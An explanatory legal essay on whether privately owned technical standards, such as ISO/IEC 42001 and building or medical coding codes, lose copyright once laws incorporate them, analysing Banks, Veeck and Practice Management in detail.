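# Privately owned technical standards in AI law: whether anyone may copy them once regulators adopt them

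## How a private standard becomes part of the law

Legislatures and agencies often give legal force to privately written technical standards by naming them in statutes or regulations. The organizations that wrote the standards usually continue to sell them and claim copyright in them. US courts have disagreed for decades about whether the public may copy such standards, and they have still not reached a consensus, according to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares legal and policy reports for Congress.

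One such standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023). It sets requirements for the policies and procedures an organization uses to manage its AI systems. The 51-page document costs 225 Swiss francs from either ISO or its co-publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under ISO's *Terms and conditions of sale*, buyers receive a licence to use the text but may not reproduce or distribute it.

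If a regulator required AI companies to comply with that standard, would people need ISO's permission to copy it? An auditor would want to quote its clauses in a report. A deployer, meaning a company that uses an AI system in its own business, would want to give every engineer the text. Someone who thought the rule too weak might want to post all of it online.

### Standards bodies

A standards body is a private organization that writes and publishes technical standards, and it usually funds part of this work by selling them. It brings together experts and interested parties in a field to find a text they can agree on. ASTM International, a non-profit that publishes standards for many industries, puts every draft through several rounds of voting and peer review. Every five years it reviews each standard and reapproves, revises or withdraws it.

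Some of these bodies depend heavily on selling their standards. ASTM earns about 70% of its revenue this way, according to Judge Restrepo (2026) in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, a copyright decision of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. The share was lower at the Southern Building Code Congress International (SBCCI), a non-profit that wrote building, plumbing and fire codes. Code sales reportedly brought in about $3 million of its $9 million annual income, a figure that appears in the Department of Justice's *Southern Building Code v. Veeck* brief to the Supreme Court. Neither figure separates standards that have become law from those that have not, so neither measures what a body would lose if only the former became free to copy.

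ASTM and SBCCI also wrote for different readers. Manufacturers, engineers and builders use ASTM's standards whether or not any law mentions them. SBCCI produced model codes, texts written for governments to enact as law. About 2,400 of its 14,500 members were cities, counties, states and government agencies.

### Incorporation by reference

Legislatures rarely print a standard in full in their own statute books. Instead, they incorporate it by reference, which means making an outside document part of a law by naming it. The town of Anna, Texas, enacted five of SBCCI's codes this way, with an ordinance adopting them "as though they were copied herein fully". SBCCI charged governments nothing for adopting its codes, but in a notice on each code it told them to adopt the code only by reference and never to set it out word for word in the ordinance.

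Adopting private standards into law saves governments a good deal of money and brings in expertise that few legislatures have. Federal policy generally steers agencies towards "voluntary consensus standards" from private bodies rather than government-written ones. But the practice creates a problem of notice because, as Restrepo observed, people may face penalties for violating a technical standard whose text they cannot find in the public code.

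The law normally adopts a particular edition of a standard, while the standards body keeps revising it. The UpCodes case concerned ten ASTM standards for steel and aluminium in construction. ASTM had updated nine of them since they became law, so builders had to follow versions that ASTM no longer regarded as current. An ISO licence for a single user likewise covers only the edition bought, and ISO reserves the right to withdraw a publication. A law could therefore name a text that its owner has stopped selling.

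Sometimes there is a further step between the law and the standard. Indirect incorporation happens when a law adopts one document, which in turn adopts another by name. Philadelphia's building rules are an example:

- The Philadelphia Building Code provides that the "2018 International Building Code" is "hereby adopted as the Philadelphia Building Code".
- The International Building Code is a model code from another private body, the International Code Council. Under its chapter 35, the standards it refers to "are part of this code to the extent of the reference".
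- One of its provisions reads: "Steel pipe piles shall conform to the material requirements in ASTM A252."
- ASTM A252 contains the technical rule itself. The wall of a pile may be at most 12.5% thinner than its nominal thickness. For a nominal half-inch wall, that makes a minimum of 0.4375 inches.

A contractor driving piles in Philadelphia therefore has to consult three documents, two of which belong to private organizations. The city's ordinance does not mention A252. In direct incorporation, lawmakers name the standard they are making binding, but here they named a large code and adopted whatever standards it incorporated. The phrase "to the extent of the reference" allows a code to mention a standard without adopting all of it. The Third Circuit found no such limit for A252, because the code does not single out particular provisions and a builder therefore needs the whole standard to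 find the material requirements.

### What copyright covers

Section 106 of the US Copyright Act gives the copyright owner of an original work exclusive rights, including the rights to reproduce it, prepare derivative works such as translations and adaptations, and sell copies to the public. Copyright normally protects a standard written by a private body, but it does not protect a text that federal employees write as part of their official duties.

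The rights cover only the way a work expresses its content. Section 102(b) of the Act excludes from protection any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, [or] principle". Facts are also unprotected, though an original explanation or arrangement of them is protected. So an engineer may tell colleagues, in her own words, that a pile wall can be no more than 12.5% under its nominal thickness. ASTM can claim its sentences, its explanatory notes and the original arrangement of its material. Similarly, an auditor could turn the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 into a checklist, provided the checklist did not follow the standard's wording and structure too closely.

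That freedom is limited in practice. A paraphrase is not much use when a penalty depends on the exact words. A buyer may also have agreed by contract not to do things that copyright law allows. ISO's terms require an additional licence for the "operationalization" of a standard in compliance software, a requirement that could well cover a checklist. Unlike copyright, which binds everyone, such a contract binds only the people who accepted it.

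Occasionally wording loses its copyright protection too. Under the merger doctrine, when an idea or fact can be expressed in only one way (or, on some statements of the rule, only a few), nobody can own the expression, because that would amount to owning the idea. A building code can be written in many ways, so the doctrine would not ordinarily affect its copyright. Courts have divided on whether enacting the code into law changes this.

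Someone who wants to copy a standard without permission can argue either that the text has no copyright or that the particular copying is excused despite the copyright. A text without copyright is in the public domain, so copyright law does not stop anyone from copying it for any purpose, including a commercial one. The Fifth Circuit held in *Veeck* (2002) that model codes are in the public domain once enacted as law. Fair use is a defence that permits some copying of a work that remains under copyright. The copier has to prove it, and the court weighs four statutory factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. The outcome depends heavily on the facts, so one copier's victory does not settle the next case. UpCodes, a company with a searchable online library of building codes, won on fair use in 2026, but only at a preliminary stage,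 where the question was whether its defence would probably succeed. A court may also refuse to enforce a valid copyright because the owner has misused it, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Practice Management* (1997).

### Reading, keeping, passing on and publishing

"Access" to a standard can mean several things, and copyright bears on them differently.

The owner of a standard has no exclusive right to control who reads it. Anyone who finds a lawful copy in a library or a town hall may study it. The obstacles are the price and the difficulty of finding a copy. Some rules on public availability only require that people be able to read the standard, and many standards bodies now offer free online versions while charging for print or for better functions.

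People who have to comply with a standard want to search it, mark it up and return to it. This often means making another copy, which involves the copyright holder's right of reproduction. ISO's single-user licence allows the buyer to store the file on personal devices but not on a shared system, even inside the same company. A company needs a further licence to post the file on its intranet, according to ISO's help page *Can I post the standard I have purchased on the intranet*. A buyer of the paper version may not photocopy it without written authorization. Buyers also may not give the text to an AI model to summarize or answer questions about, unless ISO or one of its partners has licensed that use separately.

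An auditor may need to send a client the clause that the client has failed to meet, and a deployer may need to show a supplier what to build. Both would be distributing the text as well as reproducing it, though only to a few people with a reason to have it. ISO's terms prohibit disclosing a standard to third parties beyond what the licence type permits, and they require an additional licence to reproduce any part of a standard in an internal or external report. ISO may charge three times the licence fee for an unauthorized disclosure, on top of any damages.

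A website or rival publisher may publish a standard for anyone to read, including people who would otherwise have bought it. The public gains most from this kind of copying, and the standards body has the most to lose.

Nearly all the American litigation concerns the publication of standards. Auditors and deployers would more often want to make a working copy or share an extract, and a decision that lets a public website publish a standard does not automatically cover them. If the text is in the public domain, they may copy it too. But if the website won on fair use, its reason for copying counted in its favour, and a company that copies a standard simply to avoid buying more licences has a weaker reason.

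### *Wheaton* and *Banks*

The argument that nobody can own a text with the force of law goes back to two nineteenth-century disputes between publishers of court decisions.

The first is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834). As the Court's reporter, Henry Wheaton had prepared its decisions for publication, producing twelve volumes covering 1816 to 1827. His successor, Richard Peters, then published a condensed series that included Wheaton's cases, and Wheaton sued. His lawyers argued that an author has a perpetual property right in his work under the common law, the law judges develop through their decisions, regardless of what Congress provided. The Court disagreed. It held that once an author publishes a work, the exclusive right to print copies exists only because Congress created it, and the author must meet every condition Congress set. At the time, these included depositing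 the title with a court clerk, placing a notice in the newspapers and delivering a copy to the Department of State. Justice McLean sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Wheaton had met these conditions, according to an account from Middle Tennessee State University.

Later courts remember a remark at the end of the decision. The justices agreed unanimously, without giving a reason, that no reporter could hold copyright in the Court's written opinions and that the justices had no power to grant him one.

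The U.S. Supreme Court gave reasons in *Banks v. Manchester* (1888), which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces in full. An Ohio statute directed the state's court reporter to copyright the law reports for the state. Ohio then gave a printing firm the sole right to publish them for two years, and the firm assigned its contract to Banks & Brothers of New York. A man named Manchester copied two of the decisions from an authorized publication and printed them in his *American Law Journal* in November 1884. The judges had written everything he copied, including the headnotes that summarized the rulings.

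Banks & Brothers lost. The Court reasoned that copyright depended entirely on the statute, which gave it to authors and proprietors. The reporter had written none of the material. The judges had written it, but under the statute a judge was not the "author" or "proprietor" of an opinion he prepared, so he had no copyright to transfer to the state, and the state had none to give the printer.

The Court called the question "one of public policy" and gave two reasons why judges were in this position. First, judges receive a fixed salary from the public treasury and can have "no pecuniary interest or proprietorship, as against the public at large" in what they produce. Second, their work is the authentic statement of the law, which, "binding every citizen, is free for publication to all".

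In *Banks*, the public had paid the judges and their opinions were law, so it did not matter which of these two grounds was decisive. For a private standard, the two grounds lead to opposite results. The public does not pay the volunteers and staff who draft a building code, and the body that publishes it relies on sales, so on the first ground its copyright should survive enactment. But the code binds everyone who builds in a town that adopts it, so on the second ground anyone should be able to publish it.

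The wording of *Banks* partly supports both readings. The subject of the sentence about binding every citizen is "the whole work done by the judges", which suggests that the Court had only official authors in mind. But the reason it gives, that people are bound, applies just as well to a text by someone else. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court stated the government edicts doctrine as a rule about authorship, under which judges and legislators cannot hold copyright in what they write in their official role. That rule supports the narrower reading, although the Court described the principle behind it as "no one can own the law". The Fifth Circuit had to choose between the two grounds in *Veeck* (2002), and its judges split over them.

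## The Veeck decision: an enacted model code may be copied as law

Peter Veeck ran Regional Web, a non-commercial website about north Texas, and in 1997 he decided to post local building codes there. His home town of Denison had adopted one of SBCCI's codes. He could not find it in local bookshops or libraries, so he ordered SBCCI's 1994 codes on computer disk, then learned that Denison used the 1988 version. Two smaller towns in the region, Anna and Savoy, had adopted the 1994 edition.

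Veeck also said that he visited about twenty towns and could not buy a complete copy of the codes in any of them. He was not very persistent, judging by the Fifth Circuit's *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International Inc* (2001), the first of its two decisions in his case. Staff at Savoy's city hall told him that the public works department had the codes, but he did not follow up. In Anna, he gave up after twice finding the city clerk out. Both towns had fewer than 1,000 residents.

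The disks came with a copyright notice and a licence that prohibited copying and distribution. Veeck still posted the text of five codes on his website, covering building, fire prevention, gas, mechanical systems and plumbing. He labelled them the building codes of Anna and Savoy and did not mention SBCCI. The five codes had cost him $385, according to the Department of Justice. Violating them was a criminal misdemeanour.

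### From an injunction to a 9–6 reversal

SBCCI demanded that Veeck stop. He sued for a declaration that he had not infringed its copyright, and SBCCI counterclaimed for infringement, unfair competition and breach of contract. The district court saw no factual dispute that needed a trial and ruled for SBCCI on copyright. It permanently barred Veeck from posting the codes and ordered him to pay SBCCI's attorneys' fees plus $2,500, the statutory minimum of $500 for each code.

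Veeck appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A three-judge panel upheld the ruling two to one in February 2001. Judge Jacques Wiener wrote that SBCCI could enforce its copyright "as long as the citizenry has reasonable access" to the codes. Judge F.A. Little dissented because he thought that enactment had put the codes in the public domain and that their wording had merged with the law it expressed.

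In September 2001 the Fifth Circuit voted to rehear the case en banc, meaning before all its active judges. In June 2002 it ruled for Veeck by nine votes to six. Judge Edith Jones's majority opinion in *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International, Inc.* (2002) adopted both of Little's arguments, either of which would have been enough for Veeck to win. All six dissenters joined an opinion by Wiener, and four of them also supported a separate one by Judge Patrick Higginbotham.

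SBCCI then asked the Supreme Court to review the case. The Court asked the Department of Justice for its view, the Department advised against review, and the Court declined the case in 2003. The Court does not endorse a decision by declining to review it, so *Veeck* binds federal courts only in the Fifth Circuit's three states.

### Who is the author of a law?

Jones's main argument was that nobody can hold copyright in the law, whoever drafted it:

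1. The Copyright Act does not give anyone copyright in the law. The Supreme Court had interpreted earlier copyright statutes this way in *Wheaton* and *Banks*.
2. "The law" includes statutes, ordinances and regulations as well as judges' opinions.
3. It makes no difference who wrote the text or who paid for the work.
4. Anna and Savoy enacted SBCCI's codes, which made the codes law in those towns.
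5. SBCCI therefore cannot stop anyone from copying them as the law of Anna and Savoy.

The parties mainly disagreed about whether it mattered who wrote the code. SBCCI read the remarks in *Banks* about judges' salaries as a point about incentives, which a private drafter gets only from copyright. Jones replied that the Supreme Court had mentioned salaries only to explain why the public, not the judge, owns a judge's work. She also cited *Callaghan v. Myers*, decided a month after *Banks*, in which the Court let a state's reporter claim copyright in his own additions to the law reports. He was a state employee, so a public salary could not be what ruled out copyright.

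*Callaghan* shows that a salary is not the test, but the reporter in that case, unlike the judges in *Banks*, had no power to make law. Another narrow reading of *Banks* is therefore possible, in which only official lawmakers are denied copyright. That reading fits both cases and would leave SBCCI's copyright intact. Wiener essentially held this view. He thought that *Banks* depended on the kind of author, not the kind of text, and that it covered only officials whom taxpayers pay to produce or interpret the law.

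To overcome this objection, Jones had to explain how a private organization's text comes to belong to the public. She took her explanation from *Building Officials & Code Administrators v. Code Technology* (*BOCA*), a 1980 decision of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of New England.

BOCA was another private writer of model codes. *The Public Access Doctrine in Copyright Law* (Hansen, 1982) recounts how Massachusetts licensed BOCA's 1978 code, changed it slightly and issued it as the state building code. The state agreed to refer anyone who wanted a copy to BOCA. When a publisher, Code Technology, released its own edition without permission, a district court temporarily stopped it. The First Circuit lifted that order because it doubted that BOCA would win. It reasoned that "the citizens are the authors of the law, and therefore its owners", even if someone else drafts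 the provisions, because a law gets its authority from public consent.

Jones applied the same idea to Anna and Savoy. She pointed out that private experts and interest groups contribute to lawmaking all the time. When a town council enacts a proposed text, it acts for the public, so the public is the law's final author.

*BOCA* gave Jones only limited support. The First Circuit was reviewing a temporary order, and it sent the case back for more evidence without deciding whether the copyright had survived. It called citizen authorship a "metaphorical concept". Wiener said the idea had "feel-good" appeal but did not describe what had happened, since the towns' officials had deliberately avoided the expense of writing a code. Jones also acknowledged in a footnote that if citizens literally owned the law, a town might claim the right, as their representative, to stop people copying it. She relied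 on the settled rule that statutes are in the public domain to prevent this, so the metaphor cannot establish that rule by itself.

I find her argument from consequences more persuasive than the metaphor.

Three law professors had taken credit for drafting a statute on federal court jurisdiction. If private drafters kept their copyright after enactment, those professors could probably have claimed copyright in a section of the United States Code. Lobbyists who draft bills could do the same. One of SBCCI's supporters answered that such people do not assert copyright in practice, but Jones saw no reason to make the public depend on their generosity.

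Wiener would have made an exception for technical codes because they are long, require expertise and affect fewer people than an ordinary statute. But tax law is also long and technical, and nobody claims copyright in it. SBCCI's codes also affected more people than just builders, because they covered the use and maintenance of existing buildings.

Hansen had raised the opposite worry, that *BOCA* might strip copyright from anything that enters the public record, even a James Joyce novel that becomes the subject of a lawsuit. Jones's version of the argument does not go that far, because a novel in a court file does not bind anyone the way Anna's building code binds everyone who builds there.

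### Why a copy at the town office was not enough

SBCCI also argued that the Supreme Court's phrase "free for publication to all" in *Banks* reflected due process, the constitutional principle that people must be able to find out what the law requires before the state punishes them. On that view, a court should ask whether the public has enough access in practice. Anyone could inspect the codes at a town office and copy parts of them, so SBCCI thought the requirement was met.

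The panel had largely accepted this in 2001. It found no evidence that either town had refused to show Veeck the codes, and it did not think a small town violates the Constitution if its clerk is out when someone asks to see them. If SBCCI's copyright had kept Veeck from getting a copy, the panel would probably have invalidated it.

The full court held that the case did not depend on whether the public had adequate access to the code. Jones noted that the *Banks* opinion does not mention due process and concerns what copyright law covers. The opinion also refers to publishing the law, which goes well beyond reading it. People copy laws to comply with them, to campaign for changes, to inform a neighbourhood association or "simply to amuse". A resident annoyed by the complexity of Anna's building code should be able to quote it in a newspaper advertisement, and permission to consult a copy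 at the town office would not give her that right.

SBCCI said it would not abuse its position, and it produced several dozen letters giving people permission to copy, each of which limited how much they could use. SBCCI also accepted that a town could post its own code online as fair use, but it expressly reserved its rights when it let North Carolina building officials put a code on a website closed to the public. Jones concluded that under this arrangement the law would be freely available only as long as SBCCI chose not to sue.

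Because of this holding, the weakness of Veeck's search did not matter. He would have had the same right to post the codes if both clerks had handed him a copy on his first visit. Wiener saw this as the central mistake. He agreed that people must be able to see the law, and thought that someone prosecuted under a code that was really unavailable would have a good defence. But he regarded unlimited republication as a separate right, which nobody needs to know the law.

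### The merger argument

Jones also gave a reason that would protect Veeck even if *Banks* applied only to official authors. It relies on the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording that is the only way to express a fact or idea:

1. What the building code of Anna provides is a fact, just as the content of the US Constitution is.
2. Only the enacted wording expresses that fact accurately. Courts start from a law's exact words, so a paraphrase has no authority.
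3. Copyright therefore does not protect the wording as a statement of Anna's law.

SBCCI objected that there are many ways to write a building code, and that at least two rival organizations were selling their own. The panel had agreed, because it asked whether the wording and the idea had merged when SBCCI wrote the codes. Jones looked instead at what Veeck was trying to express when he copied them. Veeck wanted to report the law of two towns, which he could not have done by copying a rival's code.

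Higginbotham called this reasoning "wholly tautological". Everyone agreed that, before enactment, SBCCI's wording was one of many possible ways to write a code. It became the only way to state Anna's law because Anna adopted it. The court had to decide whether adoption ends the copyright, so in his view the merger argument restated the majority's conclusion.

The objection is strong. Nobody can reword Anna's code and still publish the official text, but the same is true of a novel if its "idea" is taken to be its exact text, and novels keep their copyright. Laws differ because their exact words bind people, which is the reason already given in the argument from *Banks*. Judge Learned Hand observed in 1930 that a play can be described at many levels of generality, and that nobody can fix the point where protected expression ends and unprotected ideas begin. Wiener concluded from this that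 a court has to weigh the competing policies before it decides what a work's idea is. He allowed that some individual provisions might merge, but not a whole code.

The merger argument is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Jones's opinion. She insisted that merger determines whether a text can have copyright and is not merely a defence for a particular copier. Yet she let SBCCI keep its copyright in the same words when they appear as a model code. That result would be easier to explain if merger protected only a particular use, such as stating the law. The Department of Justice defended the decision on the basis of *Banks* and described the merger holding without arguing for it.

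### What SBCCI kept

Jones wrote for the majority that SBCCI's works "retain their protected status" under copyright as model codes. Veeck won because he copied only what the towns had enacted and presented it as their law. It did not matter that he had copied from SBCCI's disks instead of the towns' copies. But the court said its decision "might well be the opposite" if he had posted the texts as SBCCI's model codes, or had mixed enacted provisions indiscriminately with parts the towns had not adopted.

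The dissenters doubted that Veeck had met even this condition. He had left out the enacting ordinances, and Anna's ordinance contained rules on conflicts with earlier town laws and on which officials would enforce the codes. SBCCI also alleged, for the first time before the full court, that the towns had rejected some provisions, but the majority found no evidence for this in the record.

Higginbotham questioned how much the remaining copyright was worth. He argued that a publisher could print adopted model codes with a list of the governments that had adopted them and owe SBCCI nothing, so only a code that no government had adopted would still be protected. He was probably right about codes that towns enact without changes. The copyright matters more when a government amends a code or adopts only part of it, because a publisher then has to separate the enacted text from the rest.

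This separation was hard to apply in *Int'l Code Council Inc. v. UpCodes Inc* (U.S. District Court, 2020), which concerned 40 model codes on the UpCodes website. The court held that the International Code Council could not object to UpCodes posting codes in the form that jurisdictions had adopted. But UpCodes might have infringed by posting them as model codes, or by posting marked-up versions that showed how the enacted text differed from the model. It was unclear from the record whether UpCodes had posted only the law, so the court refused to decide the case without a trial.

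Jones also confined the holding to model codes and distinguished standards written for other purposes to which a law merely refers.

### May a town agree to leave the copyright in place?

Higginbotham's second objection was based on democratic choice. A town could hire lawyers and engineers to write its own code and recover the cost through taxes or by charging for copies. Its elected officials could instead accept a finished code on the owner's terms. Anna and Savoy chose the finished code, and he did not think federal judges should take that option away unless Congress told them to.

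In *Banks*, Ohio's legislature had also made a choice, providing for the state to copyright its law reports, but the Supreme Court did not enforce it. So the approval of elected officials cannot be enough to create exclusive rights in the law. Higginbotham replied that SBCCI, unlike Ohio, already held a valid copyright before any town acted, and that those who wanted to end it needed a better reason than a general appeal to public ownership.

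The facts gave him little support. SBCCI signed no licensing agreements with the governments that adopted its codes and did not keep track of them. It is hard to see how Anna had agreed that its residents would not copy their own building code. Massachusetts, by contrast, had accepted BOCA's licence terms, and Hansen saw this as a good reason to treat BOCA as the only rightful publisher. Even so, the First Circuit was sceptical of BOCA's claim.

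SBCCI's supporters also invoked section 201(e) of the Copyright Act, which limits governments' power to seize an author's copyright. Jones answered that SBCCI had urged towns to adopt its codes and had to accept the legal consequences. That answer would not apply to an organization whose text a government adopted without asking.

Veeck had also accepted a licence when he bought the disks. Higginbotham would have ruled against him solely for breaking its terms. The majority ordered the dismissal of SBCCI's claims but did not discuss whether such a contract could prevent a buyer from copying an enacted code. *Veeck* is therefore weak authority for someone who has agreed by contract not to copy a standard.

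### Wiener's alternative

Wiener wanted courts to weigh the policies on the facts of each case. Veeck neither lived nor worked in Anna or Savoy, had copied almost everything and had never been refused access. Wiener thought the balance tipped "slightly yet undeniably" towards SBCCI, but only against Veeck and people in the same position. A resident or contractor who needed to copy provisions could rely on fair use or on SBCCI's implied permission. Wiener also pointed to a 1995 statute that directs federal agencies to use private standards, and to White House guidance that requires agencies to respect the owner's copyright. These show that the federal government wanted to use such standards without ending their copyright, but they do not address what happens when a town enacts one.

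His approach would have preserved more of SBCCI's control while allowing the copying that people need for compliance. But only some people would be free to copy the text, and a copier might have to go to court to find out whether he was one of them. Little had already noticed this problem in 2001. The panel accepted that contractors could quote the codes for their work, but contractors were among the people who would use Veeck's website. Under the majority's rule, a copier has to establish only what the town enacted and present it as such.

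The Fifth Circuit has since applied that rule to a commercial seller and to foreign law. The Canadian Standards Association holds Canadian copyrights in its model codes, and Canadian statutes and regulations incorporate more than 40% of them, according to IP Update's *Canadian Legal Code?* (2024). The court held in 2024 that Gordon Knight's companies did not infringe US copyright by selling their own versions, and it rejected the association's attempts to distinguish *Veeck*, as 600 Camp's *Oh Canada* (2024) reports. A Tulane Law Review note, *Copyright in the Code*, criticizes the court for relying on *Veeck*'s holding without addressing the flaws in its reasoning. The association asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the government edicts and merger doctrines remove copyright protection from a work once a law incorporates it. On 21 January 2025, the Court declined to hear the case,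 according to SCOTUSblog's *Canadian Standards Association v. P.S. Knight Company, Limited* (2025).

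## The Practice Management decision: a required coding system keeps its copyright, but misuse blocks enforcement

Five years before *Veeck*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided a similar dispute about a medical reference work. The American Medical Association (AMA), a trade association for doctors, publishes *Current Procedural Terminology* (CPT), which gives a five-digit code to each procedure a doctor may perform. Code 01730, for example, means "Anesthesia for all closed procedures on humerus and elbow". Doctors put the codes on bills to show insurers what they did.

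The AMA first published CPT in 1966 and revises it every year. By 1997 it listed more than six thousand procedures, according to Judge Browning's opinion for the Ninth Circuit in *Practice Management Information Corporation v. the American Medical Association* (1997). CPT is an extrinsic standard, meaning a work written for other purposes that a law later refers to or requires people to use. The AMA had been publishing CPT for years before the government needed it, whereas SBCCI wrote its building codes for towns to enact.

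### The 1983 agreement

In 1977, Congress told the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA) to establish a uniform code for doctors' services. HCFA ran Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes mainly for older people and people on low incomes. It is now the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Instead of writing its own code, HCFA made an agreement with the AMA in February 1983. Harris, Norris, Proctor and colleagues (2026), the lawyers in a new case against the AMA, attached the text to their *Complaint*. Its main terms were:

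- The AMA gave HCFA a free, irrevocable and non-exclusive licence to copy and distribute CPT as part of HCFA's own coding system.
- HCFA promised to adopt CPT and "not to use any other system of procedure nomenclature" for reporting doctors' services.
- HCFA also promised to require CPT in the programmes it administered, where its legal powers and budget allowed.
- Only CPT's Editorial Panel could revise the codes. The AMA nominated seven of its ten members, HCFA nominated one, and two insurance groups could nominate one each.
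- Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

The free licence mainly benefited the government. Doctors and insurers could use HCFA's copies only for purposes directly related to its programmes, and they generally needed the AMA's permission for anything else.

The agreement bound only HCFA, but regulations made CPT compulsory for others. A Medicaid regulation required states to follow a federal manual, and the manual required them to use only HCFA's coding system, which included CPT. The regulation therefore incorporated CPT indirectly, whereas California's own regulations incorporated it by name.

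CPT's legal role has grown since the case. In 2000, the Department of Health and Human Services made it a standard code set for electronic billing under HIPAA, a 1996 health insurance law. That rule also covers private insurers, and violations can bring civil penalties of up to $50,000 each.

### A dispute about a discount

Practice Management Information Corporation published medical books and bought copies of CPT to resell. In 1994 it asked the AMA for a volume discount and did not get one. It was also unhappy with the quality of the copies, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in the Supreme Court in 1998. The company announced it would publish its own version of the codes, with "its own corrections", and sued for a declaration that the AMA could not stop it.

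Practice Management argued that CPT had become law, and so had lost its copyright, when HCFA required people to use it. It also argued that the AMA had misused the copyright by making HCFA promise to use no other coding system. The district court rejected both arguments and temporarily barred the company from publishing CPT.

Practice Management was a less sympathetic copier than Peter Veeck, who posted the codes of two towns for anyone to read. Practice Management wanted to sell a corrected edition of a book already on sale. The Department pointed out that this edition might infringe the AMA's separate right to prepare derivative works, and that the public's right to know the official codes could not justify changing them.

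### Why the copyright survived

Browning considered the two reasons for the *Banks* decision, that the public pays judges' salaries and that the law binds everyone, and found that neither ended the AMA's copyright.

The first did not apply, because no public salary paid for CPT. Judges don't need copyright as an incentive to write opinions, but the AMA relied on that incentive to produce CPT and keep it current. Browning also worried about other works that the law requires people to use. Federal rules required electric toys to have a power cord described in the National Electrical Code, and one appeals court required lawyers to follow a commercial citation manual, *The Bluebook*. If required use ended copyright, the owners of all these works could lose theirs.

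Eight organizations, including ASTM, filed briefs supporting the AMA. The court repeated a warning from non-profit standards bodies that they could not continue developing standards if adoption put their texts in the public domain. These bodies had an obvious interest in saying so, and the court cited no financial evidence for the claim.

On the second ground, Browning read *Banks* as a rule about due process, the reading that Jones later rejected in *Veeck*. This greatly affected the result because it changed the question from who may publish to whether users could get a copy. No evidence showed that anyone who wanted to use CPT had trouble getting it, and Practice Management did not allege that the AMA had restricted access or planned to. Browning described the company as "a putative copier wishing to share in the AMA's statutory monopoly".

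This part of the decision depends on the evidence in 1997, when a copy cost $40 to $50. A copy now costs $137.89, and a medical practice that wants the codes in its billing software pays an annual fee of $82.50 plus $18.50 per user. A later challenger could try to prove that these terms keep people from the codes, but a high price might not be enough. The Department argued that due process depends on whether the law is available to the people it governs. Patients may want to check their bills against CPT, but the billing rules do not require them to use it, so their complaint would be weaker than a doctor's.

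Browning also described what could happen if the AMA ever cut off access:

- HCFA could end its agreement with the AMA, or use a regulation or contract to require better access.
- Someone accused of infringement could plead fair use, or argue that due process entitled them to the text.
- A court could order compulsory licensing, which would let others copy CPT in return for a reasonable royalty.

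He thought compulsory licensing was "perhaps most relevant", though the Supreme Court had reversed, on other grounds, one of the two decisions he cited for it. Nobody had been denied access, so the court did not have to decide whether any of these remedies would work. The Department added a remedy against the rule rather than the copyright, saying that due process might prohibit HCFA from requiring the codes if the public could not reasonably get them.

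Browning's use of earlier cases is less convincing. He accurately cited the First Circuit's *BOCA* decision as one that had left a private copyright in place, but the copier had won that appeal, and Jones later relied on the same decision to reach the opposite result. Browning had better support from a Second Circuit case about used-car valuations that states required insurers to consult. The court noted that schools have long assigned copyrighted textbooks to meet a mandatory curriculum, and that nobody thinks the books lose their copyright.

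Practice Management also argued that required use had turned CPT into an unprotected idea or industry standard. Browning answered in a footnote that the copyright stopped only "wholesale copying of an existing system", and that competitors could still write a better one and lobby the government to adopt it. That answer holds only if the government can adopt a competitor's system, and HCFA had promised not to.

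The decision did not settle how much of CPT is protected. Practice Management had not appealed the finding that the work was original enough for copyright, and it wanted to copy the whole book. The Department noted that a court in another case might separate the protected parts from the unprotected ones. Someone who copied only a few code numbers could therefore have a defence that Practice Management did not have.

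### Why the AMA still lost

Copyright misuse is a defence that bars enforcement while the owner uses the copyright to gain control that copyright law does not grant. The AMA's copyright allowed it to stop people from copying CPT, but not to stop a government agency from using somebody else's codes. The AMA had made this restriction a condition of the licence. The Ninth Circuit held that imposing it was misuse, and expressly adopted the defence for the first time.

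The AMA replied that it had never insisted on being the only supplier, and that HCFA had wanted a single code because that was more efficient. Browning agreed that HCFA could decide to use CPT alone. He objected to the binding promise, which kept HCFA from changing its mind while the agreement lasted. It did not matter to him who had asked for the clause, although he could not see what HCFA gained from it.

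HCFA could end the agreement on 90 days' notice without a penalty, which the district court had counted in the AMA's favour. Browning mentioned this in a footnote but did not explain why it made no difference to the misuse finding. One possible answer is that HCFA could leave only by ending the whole agreement, so it could not try a competitor's codes for one branch of medicine while keeping CPT for the rest. The agreement let HCFA keep using CPT if the AMA ended it, but had no matching term for when HCFA ended it.

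The AMA also argued that misuse required proof of an antitrust violation. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, following the Fourth Circuit's 1990 decision in *Lasercomb*. Practice Management only had to show that the AMA had used its copyright contrary to the purpose of copyright law, and the text of the agreement was enough. The defense succeeded even though the clause had not harmed Practice Management, which had no competing system to offer HCFA.

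Misuse prevents an owner from enforcing a copyright for as long as the misuse continues, but the copyright remains valid. The Ninth Circuit's *17.25 Copyright—Affirmative Defense—Copyright Misuse*, a commentary for judges that it updated in August 2026, still describes the defence this way. It adds that the defence's limits remain unclear because courts often find no infringement and never reach the question of misuse.

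### How summaries get the decision wrong

In *Practice Management*, the court rejected the argument that required use had turned CPT into uncopyrightable law, but it refused to enforce the AMA's copyright because the AMA had misused it. Many summaries report only one of these holdings.

The new *Complaint* against the AMA describes the decision as a ruling that the copyright was unenforceable, without mentioning that the same court upheld the copyright. MedCity News' *Patient Group Sues AMA, Says the Org Shouldn't Be Charging for CPT* likewise reports that the suit revives a theory that has already succeeded. The misuse theory did succeed, but the article presents the suit as resting on the claim that CPT has become part of the law, an argument that failed in 1997.

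The original opinion may have added to the confusion by ordering judgment for Practice Management as if the company had won on every claim. In January 1998, the Ninth Circuit amended the opinion in a short order, *Practice Management Information Corporation v. the American Medical Association* (1998), which added the words "on its copyright misuse claim".

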